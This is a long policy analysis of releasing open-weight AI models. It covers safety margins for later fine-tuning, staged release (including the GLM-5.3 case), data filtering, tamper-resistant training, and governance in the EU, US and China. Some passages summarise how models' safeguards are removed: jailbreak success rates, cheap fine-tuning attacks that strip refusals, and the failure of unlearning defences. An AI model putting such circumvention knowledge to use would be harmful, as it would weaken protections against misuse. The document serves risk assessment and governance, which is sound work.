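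In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes recall as the Act's strongest tool. Recalling an open-weight model could deter companies from using it in products, but it wouldn't remove existing copies. Fines and pre-release tests are therefore likely to be more effective.

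The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Critics have complained about the pace and resources of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). A team of that size can review reports from a few dozen developers, but it can't track thousands of modified models.

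### Objections to the code

The best-known objection comes from Meta, which refused to sign the code, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also argued that it would slow the development and use of advanced AI in Europe.

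The Commission responds to the charge that the code goes beyond the Act by saying that the code is only one way to meet existing duties and that developers can choose another. This is legally correct, but developers that do so have to justify their choice and may face more questions, which puts pressure on them to follow the code. Some of the code's details, such as free access for outside evaluators, are also much more specific than the Act's general duty to evaluate models and reduce risks.

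Meta has a better case on uncertainty. The rule on safety margins relies on the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. An open-weight developer can't tell from that definition whether it needs to allow for one year of improvement or five. In the recitals, Samwald and colleagues defend flexible wording. They want scrutiny to be proportionate to the risk, expect developers to keep up with improving methods, and allow alternatives that work at least as well. A fixed number would also have been hard to justify, as Anthropic found with its factor of 6.

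The code could reduce the uncertainty without setting a number by requiring developers that publish weights to state how long their safety margin should last, whose modifications it covers and how much improvement it assumes. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) already gives detailed guidance on another part of the chapter, concerning who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Similar guidance on Measure 4.1 would help developers and the AI Office, which has to review the code at least every two years.

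## Choosing a release form when the margin is too thin

The model in the last example scored 54 against a limit of 60, a margin that would last three years if new methods add 2 points a year. If the company wanted the margin to last five years, it would need an enhancement allowance of 10 points, which would put the model over the limit at 64. The company would still have options other than publishing the weights or shelving the model.

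| Option | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Gives time for more tests and for defenders to prepare | The weights stay the same, and a rival may release first |
| Wider access in stages | Shows how people improve the model while the developer can still stop | The last stage is as irreversible as any other release |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Lets users adapt the model without getting the weights | Users depend on the developer's servers and rules |
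| Vetted downloads | Gives researchers and defenders the full weights | One leak makes the model public |
| A weaker model | Lowers the starting capability | Users get less, and others may close the gap |
| Changes that shrink the allowance | Leave less for later training to recover | The most durable ones have to happen during training |

### Delay, vetted downloads and weaker models

New methods arrive whether or not the model is public, but a company that waits a year can try that year's methods on its own model and replace part of its forecast with a measurement. Whether waiting widens the margin depends on the forecast's horizon. If the forecast runs to the date when the company expects the model to be obsolete, waiting leaves one year less to cover. If it always runs five years from release, waiting narrows the margin, because better methods will have raised the model's starting score.

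Rivals also limit what a delay can achieve. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), Anthropic's analysis of a Chinese competitor, reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model that also built such attacks, though less reliably than the best closed models.

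Vetted downloads let approved users keep the weights on their own machines, so the protection depends on every one of them. If each of *n* recipients has a chance *p* of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each approved recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 recipients and 63% with 100. Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and a copy was circulating publicly within about a week. Vetted downloads therefore suit a small group, and before offering them a developer should ask whether it could tolerate a leak.

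Technical versions of partial release are mostly immature. A developer can keep some of a model's layers on its own servers, but Casper and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and the constant communication with those servers slows the model down. Another method would let people hold an encrypted model that runs only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but the largest open-weight models have thousands of times more.

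Publishing a weaker model is more dependable. If later methods multiply effective computation by 3 each year, a model with a quarter of the effective computation has a margin that lasts about 15 months longer (log 4 / log 3 ≈ 1.26 years). The developer could still host the stronger model, but it would have to watch for people training the weaker model on the stronger one's output, which could use up much of the extra margin.

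### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones by the risk that remains after safeguards.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model and for versions that others may make from it | Publishes the weights with documentation, and monitors the effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and the sites that host the model | Restricts access or widens it in stages |
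| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones release until a new evaluation |

The green zone explicitly covers uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions, so a model that passes only without its enhancement allowance belongs in the yellow zone. For a hosted model, yellow usually means checking customers' identities, filtering requests and watching how people use the service, none of which is possible once the weights are public.

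A yellow rating is therefore a poor fit for an open-weight release. Staged access keeps the risk tolerable while the developer controls the model, but the last stage, publishing the weights, gives up the control that justified the earlier stages. The framework doesn't specify what evidence should move a model out of yellow. The most consistent reading is that the developer should keep the model hosted until it qualifies as green, either because tests have shown that the allowance was too large or because defences have improved, and only then publish the weights. If a published model later turns out to be red, Tse and colleagues can offer only measures for the wider community to take.

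### What each stage of access can teach

Thinking Machines describes a path from limited use through the company's servers, to monitored public use, to open weights. It also proposes stages in which selected people can train the model or study its internals. Each stage has its own purpose, and the developer can also use it to learn about enhancement.

| Stage | Purpose | What it can show about enhancement |
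|---|---|---|
| Defenders use the hosted model | Find and fix weaknesses early | How much prompts, tools and scaffolding add |
| Vetted defenders fine-tune it | Build tools that detect and block attacks | How much training for a narrow task adds |
| Vetted researchers examine the weights | Study how safeguards fail | What direct editing of the weights brings out |
| The public uses a monitored version | Reveal patterns of misuse | Which improvements people make in practice |

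If the service is flexible enough, hosted fine-tuning is probably the most informative stage, because the developer can test the model before and after each customer's training. Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, lets users choose their data, training objective and procedure, unlike the one METR had to use for GPT-4. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in making a safety argument for hosted fine-tuning, but a host can in fact monitor training and cut off a customer.

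This stage needs different rules from an ordinary service. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using it to prepare an open release will usually not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Thinking Machines lists keeping guardrails in place as an advantage of hosting. A developer could do both by giving a few trusted testers unrestricted training and everyone else a guarded service. It would still miss some misuse, because an attacker who expects the weights in three months can wait and train in private.

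Thinking Machines says the stages don't have to end in open weights, but it hasn't yet published what evidence it would require to move from one stage to the next. Özcan and colleagues also want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. A usable criterion would specify a result. For instance, the company in the example could publish the weights only if six months of unrestricted training by outside experts added less than 1 point to the company's own score of 54. A larger gain would mean that the company's fine-tuning had missed capability that others could add.

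### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI, which helped write the zone framework, tried a staged release in August 2026. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In a statement quoted by the website traeai, Z.AI acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" and promised that selected security partners would first evaluate the model "in controlled settings". According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company also admitted that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

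Z.AI released the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the company added two weeks of safety evaluation beforehand, specifically because of the model's hacking ability. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. That covers the largest cloud companies but not a hostile team with its own processors. Such a team would need serious hardware, since KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes.

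Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives detailed capability scores and compares the model with its predecessor, whose weights had been public since June, and with leading closed models.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known security flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Developing attacks on real flaws | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |
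| ExploitGym | Attack tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 293 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 4.6 | 28.3 | 34.6 |

These scores are relevant beyond the GLM-5.3 decision because both models share the same base model and Z.AI attributes every gain to later training. In about two months, that training more than tripled the number of ExploitGym tasks solved. Anyone with comparable skill, data and computation could have tried something similar with the published GLM-5.2. Few outsiders have Z.AI's resources, so the gain is an estimate of what the best-equipped ones could achieve. Developers can also underestimate such gains. Z.AI writes that hacking ability grew faster than it expected, though it must have expected some growth, since Axios reports that the company had deliberately trained the model on security tasks.

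The model card gives no results from the partners' tests or any test of the safeguards. It also doesn't mention any version fine-tuned to be more dangerous. The published scores therefore show why Z.AI was worried, but not which findings during the delay made release acceptable.

The two-week delay was also short. CAISI needed about three weeks after GLM-5.2's release to complete its assessment, and the EU's code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Z.AI had announced the length of the delay before the partners evaluated the model, and it hasn't named a result that would have extended it. Without such a result, a delay gives defenders some warning but is a weak test of whether the model should be released.

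Most of the public outside evidence came after anyone could download the model.

- On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment that, as Fasano and colleagues report, found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.
- On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.
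- In late October, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
- On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

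Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so its finding on safeguards deserves some caution, but its capability results agree with Z.AI's own. The weak safeguards also matter less than they seem to, because a skilled team could have removed stronger ones through further training.

Z.AI's delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights set a useful precedent. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying weights. The framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI presents the release as an example of staged access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.AI's temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.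 Z.AI could have kept a similar restriction on GLM-5.3 and published a less capable model.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to reduce the allowance needed for capability added after release. The most promising way is to remove hazardous documents before training, because later fine-tuning can't recover knowledge that the model never acquired, and someone would have to teach it from scratch.

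The strongest evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. A keyword list flagged documents that might concern biological threats, and a trained classifier could then check the flagged ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The researchers then attacked the filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models resisted substantially, performing more than ten times better than earlier defences applied after training.

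Three hundred million tokens is roughly the length of 2,000 books. Such an attack needs little computation, so the main obstacle is finding suitable text. This obstacle could stop a novice, but OpenAI's assumed adversary could collect data in the harmful field, and much of biology is in published papers.

People can also get around the filter without training the model, since the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt and anyone with the weights can connect a search tool. Filtering may make a model worse at searching. Casper and colleagues note that experts find answers online more easily than novices do, but they knew of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models. O'Brien and colleagues found that one form of unlearning did help against information in the prompt, until someone fine-tuned the model. For now, a developer should test a filtered model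 with a browser and a good collection of documents before claiming a smaller allowance for capability added after release.

Filtering seemed to make little difference to gpt-oss's biology scores, and this weaker result is a further reason to test. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are about one-seventeenth the size of gpt-oss-120b, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need more thorough filtering. OpenAI also removed only some of the hazardous material. The two studies used different tests and attacks, so comparing them doesn't show which difference explains the weaker result.

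Existing studies suggest that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. Thinking Machines suggests this is because much of biology consists of particular laboratory findings that a model has to read somewhere, though it accepts that a strong reasoner might work some of them out. Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary programming. GLM-5.3 gained its extra hacking ability through training done after the base model was finished. To prevent that, filtering the earlier data would have had to remove much of the programming skill that the later training built on.

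Filtering the training data also comes too late for a developer whose finished model has a thin margin, because the developer would have to retrain from scratch and might learn only at the end that the filter had failed. A developer that intends to publish a model's weights would do better to choose the filter and the model's size while planning the model.

### How much tamper resistance is worth

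Developers can still apply some methods to a trained model. One such method, tamper-resistant training, tries to make safeguards survive later fine-tuning, often by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the model until the attacks fail.

Safeguards meant to withstand fine-tuning have a poor record in outside tests. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed that small changes in how an evaluator ran the attack could make a fragile defence look durable. Casper and colleagues found that, in later work, researchers often reported that their own defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other teams attacked, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. The few that hold out longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which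 fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading unlearning methods.

Newer defences show progress under narrower conditions. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, insert a gate near the end of the model. Fine-tuning sends a correction signal, called a gradient, backwards through the model to change its weights. The gate transforms the model's internal representation *h* of an example into

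(hWhᵀ)h

where *W* is a fixed matrix chosen so that *hW* is close to zero for harmful examples. Every part of the gradient passing through the gate contains *hW* or its mirror image, so harmful examples send back almost no signal and the model learns little from them. Another component restores the model's normal output. In six combinations of model and data, attacks after fine-tuning succeeded about as rarely as before.

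However, Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't remove or replace the gate, which the developer would have to protect by encryption or some other means. Someone with ordinary open weights can delete the gate. They also limit the attacker to one processor and about 100 harmful examples, and argue that a much richer attacker could train a separate harmful model instead. This argument doesn't cover attackers like the one OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, who could pay for far more training but couldn't build a strong model from scratch.

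A developer choosing a release form should give tamper resistance almost no credit against an expert team. A defence that raises the cost of an attack from $1 to $100 may discourage an ordinary user, but not an expert team that then publishes the result. The developer could give the defence more credit if independent attackers had failed to break it with the full budget in the developer's threat scenario and freedom to change any part of the model. It would then use the score those attackers reached, without subtracting anything more for the defence. The same rule works for data filtering.

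### What a developer can still do after release

A developer can keep testing its own copy of a published model as new methods appear. Z.AI's work on GLM-5.3 was in effect such a test of GLM-5.2, and it soon made the official assessment out of date. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and found it about as good at hacking as a closed model from February. Five weeks later, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, a far more capable model on the same base. When a developer learns that its published model could become much more capable, it should revise its estimate for that model as well as write a model card for the new one.

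Published variants show only part of what others have done with a model. In early September, the *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face listed three fine-tuned versions, 37 compressed copies and about 410,000 downloads over the previous month. A developer could test three fine-tuned versions itself but not thousands, and Casper and colleagues describe testing on that scale as an unsolved problem. Researchers can sometimes infer from a model's weights which earlier model it came from, or find a hidden mark left by the developer. Tse and colleagues say people can defeat both methods with some effort. Misuse of similar hosted models may give an earlier hint of what people are doing with the downloaded ones.

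If a new test or variant shows that the model has crossed a threshold, the developer can warn the people who would face the attacks. For hacking, the warning can be specific. eWeek reports that Z.AI published a list of 2,436 flaws its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes Z.AI's service for scanning code with GLM-5.3. Maintainers can fix a flaw once they know about it, though users still have to install the fix. Biological defences take longer to build, so a warning after release helps less. The developer can also ask hosting sites to remove dangerous versions.

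The developer has the most control over what it releases next. It can withhold a stronger model, and it can avoid publishing training data or methods that would make the already published model more dangerous. If it hosts the stronger model, it can check whether customers are collecting answers in bulk to train the published one. It can also compare the gains people achieved with the published model to the gain it allowed for before release. A developer that allowed for 10 points and then saw 20 should hold back the next set of weights until it can explain the difference.

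## Who decides how much improvement to assume

Someone at the developer usually chooses how many points of later improvement a release decision allows for. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) points out that developers alone decide whether to publish weights, with no shared standards to guide them. Often nobody writes the allowance down as a number, and it follows instead from the attacker the company plans for, the tests it runs and the score it considers too high.

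### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that judged gpt-oss to be below High, also approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe the attackers the company plans for. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tests should approximate the full capability that such an attacker could extract, including by fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. The group therefore largely decides how much improvement the tests should account for. The framework also treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on capability, because elicitation keeps improving, but it doesn't specify how much to add.

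The group can only recommend, and the final decision belongs to people above it.

| Who | Power over a release | Limits on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges the model's capability and the remaining risk, then recommends what to do | OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, and chooses its chair |
| The CEO, or someone the CEO designates | Makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk, with or without the group's participation | The board can reverse the decision |
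| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions and can demand reports | The framework doesn't require it to approve each release |

The board's power to reverse a decision is much less useful for open weights, because OpenAI can't recall the copies. The board would have to examine the allowance before publication to have any effect, and the framework doesn't make that a condition of release.

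The committee, which Zico Kolter chairs, has relevant expertise. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who had evaluated frontier models for the US government at CAISI.

OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for a major release, though it may redact or summarise them to protect safety or intellectual property. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and the group's recommendation. For gpt-oss, this gave outsiders a detailed account of the experiment and an indicative threshold for one test (the 36.4% expert score on TroubleshootingBench), but not all the thresholds behind the verdict.

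A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets California's law and the EU's code. It promises "appropriate safety margins" and gives the example that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. That caution leads to stronger safeguards for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it would usually mean cancelling the release, since users can remove the safeguards. Cancelling a release is a much greater sacrifice than adding safeguards, so the people applying the rule have more reason to decide that they can rule the threshold out.

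A company that sets its own limits can also loosen them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release anything above "medium risk", but that its revised policy could allow even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The policy allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards only if it says so publicly, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. An open-weight release would have trouble meeting the last condition, because other people can remove its safeguards after release.

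Two disputes in 2026 concern whether OpenAI follows its own process. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog, that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to. Neither dispute is about open weights, but a company's own allowance for capability added after release depends on the company retaining its experts and keeping its commitments.

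### Other open-weight developers

Other developers have described their decision-making in less detail, or not at all. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework named internal councils to approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold, and Meta's framework left the judgement to senior decision-makers. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that Meta had published its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own framework. Mistral had published a framework for moderating what users type, but no further capability testing.

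Tse and colleagues list proposals for developers to set up open-source governance committees, assess security before each release and prepare emergency plans. They consider internal governance necessary but insufficient, since a developer's committee has no authority over the people who fine-tune or host the model later. They want companies that fine-tune or host models to have their own procedures. That would help with a business that retrains a model and sells it, but not with an anonymous modifier, so the original developer's committee still has to allow for changes made anonymously.

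### What limits outside reviewers

Companies usually ask outside reviewers to examine a test, but not to decide what result would stop the release. The three reviewers of OpenAI's method for gpt-oss had one hour to question the people who developed it. One urgent recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA, the test on published laboratory procedures, from the criteria for High because it covers the real task imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, arguing that it gave a unique safety signal, and said broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for that release. ProtocolQA was one of the tests on which models still trailed experts, so dropping it could have made the High threshold easier to reach.

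Newer arrangements offer independent evaluators more access. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company.

The terms of these assessments are narrower than promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working for four months on whether models try to subvert their own alignment or their successors'. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation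 with an employee who contacts them and isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and that interviews with employees matter because they reveal a reviewer's blind spots.

OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme, which OpenAI adopted voluntarily, but says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

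Neither Apollo's pilot nor Transluce's covers how much outsiders could improve a published model. A reviewer of the enhancement allowance would need the fine-tuned model, the cost of training it, the scores at each budget, and the threshold. The reviewer would also need to talk to the people who did the training, because they know which promising methods they didn't have time to try.

Confidentiality also prevents readers from knowing whether a reviewer found nothing wrong or never had the chance to look. Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Developers give up little by granting that right, and readers can then judge how much weight the review deserves.

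Reviewers also tend to start late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version, shortly before release, misses dangers that arise earlier in development. Open-weight developers have another reason to involve reviewers early. Data filtering happens before the main training, so a reviewer who sees only the finished model can't improve the filtering. After the weights are published, the usual restrictions disappear and anyone with enough hardware can run any test and publish the result, but by then the reviewer can influence only the next release.

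### Rules in the United States

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out future restrictions, and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. This approach keeps useful models available, but it relies on the government noticing danger in time. If the evidence comes from a modified version of a published model, a new restriction can apply only to later models. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order that had commissioned the report.

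An executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaims any licensing requirement. But the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. A similar order against an open-weight model would have to come before the weights are published. In 30 days, the government could do some adversarial fine-tuning if it had the weights, staff and computing power.

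According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three proposals before Congress would each give the government a clearer role by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which suits open weights best because a regulator has no control once the weights are released.

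California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report whenever they release a new model. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers making a model available for others to modify, so open-weight models are not exempt. But each developer chooses its own thresholds and how much improvement after release to allow for, and the state can penalise it for breaking its published commitments. By the rough estimate used earlier, training gpt-oss-120b took about 3% of the computation that would bring a model under the law.

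California counts a model's training compute as the original run plus any further training that a developer applies to an earlier model. Read literally, this rule might make a company a frontier developer for slightly fine-tuning someone else's very large model, though few who modify models earn enough to face the main duties.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have examined whether a developer had allowed for a reasonable amount of improvement after release. Negotiations with the governor turned it into a transparency law much like California's, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. The final version mainly requires developers to disclose their approach.

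### Rules in China

China's measures on generative AI services, in force since 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say the measures focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights more than on the dangers of advanced models.

The AI Safety Governance Framework, from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, deals with open models more directly. Tse and colleagues call it version 2.0 in their text but cite version 3.0, of September 2026. They report that, under the framework, developers and open-source communities should agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell people what risks and security responsibilities come with a downloaded model. The framework rightly treats responsibility as more widely shared once the weights are public. But warning users doesn't limit how capable a hostile user can make the model, so it can't replace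 an allowance for later improvement.

| Measure | What it asks for | Who would choose the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary access for the government before release | The developer, unless the government objects |
| Bills before Congress | Evaluation, with power to block a release | A new regulator could reject the developer's choice |
| California and New York laws | Published frameworks, reports on models and reports of incidents | The developer |
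| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Shared rules, warnings and prohibited uses | Developers, with open-source communities helping to write the rules |

### Who is best placed to decide

Developers have good reason to be the ones who measure how much a model could improve after release. OpenAI could fine-tune gpt-oss with its own training software, and few outsiders could have done this as well. Developers also know what the training data contained and which weaknesses they never fixed. But they gain customers and influence from a release, while most of the people a misused model might harm have no say in whether it is released.

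Regulators answer to the public, but they depend on developers for access and often work more slowly than new models appear. They can also be too cautious, because the public notices an attack more readily than a useful model that nobody released. Independent evaluators have less to gain from a model being released or withheld, but without a legal mandate they need the developer's permission, and the developer may not invite back an evaluator that is too critical.

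The best argument for a common standard is that without one, the least cautious developer decides for everyone. Suppose five developers have similar models that score 54 after adversarial fine-tuning. All refuse to publish a model that could reach 60, but they assume different gains from future methods.

| Developer | Allowance for future methods | Expected score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 points | 58 | Publish |
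| B | 6 points | 60 | Withhold |
| C | 8 points | 62 | Withhold |
| D | 10 points | 64 | Withhold |
| E | 12 points | 66 | Withhold |

The average allowance is 8 points, but the public gets a model released with an allowance of 4. If a sixth developer allows for only 2 points, the effective allowance falls to 2. Adding developers can lower it but never raise it, even if each makes an honest estimate. Developer A may turn out to be right, but the process does not favour the most accurate estimate over the most optimistic one.

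Özcan and colleagues describe a real case like this. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. The two companies may have judged their models safe, but outsiders could only trust that judgment.

A developer that holds back alone also loses business to those that don't. OpenAI has used this argument for shared rules on how quickly companies build more capable models, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to harmonise their frameworks and strengthen the public bodies that test models before release. It also has a commercial interest, because it mainly sells hosted models and strict rules on open weights would burden its competitors more.

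A common allowance could still be wrong, and every developer would then make the same mistake, so it is safer to standardise the assumptions behind it. A public body could fix the attacker's budget, the number of years to cover and the acceptable chance of being wrong. The last is a judgement about how much risk the public should bear, on which a company has no special expertise. The developer would then measure its own model under those assumptions, and an independent evaluator with access to the weights would repeat the most important tests. The allowance could still differ between models, but a developer couldn't reduce it by assuming a weaker attacker.

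### What a strict allowance costs

A large allowance for later improvement will sometimes block the release of a model that would never have done much harm. Researchers and defenders then lose a model they could have studied and run themselves, and small companies and poorer countries lose the chance to build on work they couldn't afford to do themselves. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national output in the long run, but they found few studies of open-weight AI specifically, so nobody can say how much of that benefit would be lost by holding models back.

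Testing costs also favour large companies. A $1 million adversarial fine-tuning run would cost about a quarter as much as the computation used to train gpt-oss-120b, which is estimated at $4 million. Requiring such a run for every model would drive out small developers whose models are nowhere near a threshold. A regulator could instead require cheap tests first, and the expensive run only for models that come close.

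*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes a broader case against restriction. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, starts with the fact that few countries have the hardware to train advanced models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters. For most other countries, downloading a model is the main way to get one they control. Gomes argues that if richer countries restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and developers under looser rules. In Gomes's view, the restriction would then make misuse harder to see without reducing it much.

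The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people get around restrictions on things that already exist. A model whose developer never publishes the weights is harder to get, unless someone steals it or another developer publishes an equivalent. The argument therefore weakens as good substitutes become scarcer, and is weakest when the model under review would be the most capable one anyone could download.

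Gomes also cites an experiment in which researchers used a fine-tuning service to remove a hosted model's safeguards with ten examples, for less than $0.20, though a host can close such a loophole.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes the alternative of publishing weights widely and controlling the hardware. Special chips would record training runs and limit how much computation an unverified user could apply, and an international body would oversee the system. This might catch a company secretly retraining a large model, but it would do little to stop people from removing a model's refusals. Removing them takes so little computation that any limit low enough to prevent it would also stop ordinary work. Older chips would also lack the controls, which Gomes acknowledges as a problem for the transition.

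Gomes expects less displacement if a restriction comes with an alternative such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. Such a service is close to hosted fine-tuning, so a developer that withholds weights can answer part of the objection by offering good hosted access that poorer users can afford, though they would still depend on a foreign company.

Özcan and colleagues answer the case for openness by arguing that a single major misuse could turn public opinion against open release and end it. If so, people who value open models also have a reason to want a cautious allowance. But the argument works only if the allowance is accurate, because one that blocked nearly every strong model would also end open release.

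### Who answers for a modified model

Suppose an expert team trains a published model to help with biological weapons and posts the result, and someone else uses it to kill people. The attacker is criminally responsible but probably can't compensate the victims' families. The families could try to sue the original developer, the team that modified the model or the site that hosted the modified version. Tse and colleagues treat the division of responsibility in such cases as an open question.

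Gomes finds that the firmest legal duties fall on companies that sell or operate modified models, and expects liability to influence commercial actors but to have little effect on non-commercial misuse. An anonymous modifier has no business to lose, and in such cases the developer is the easiest party to find and the most able to pay, even if it contributed least to the harm.

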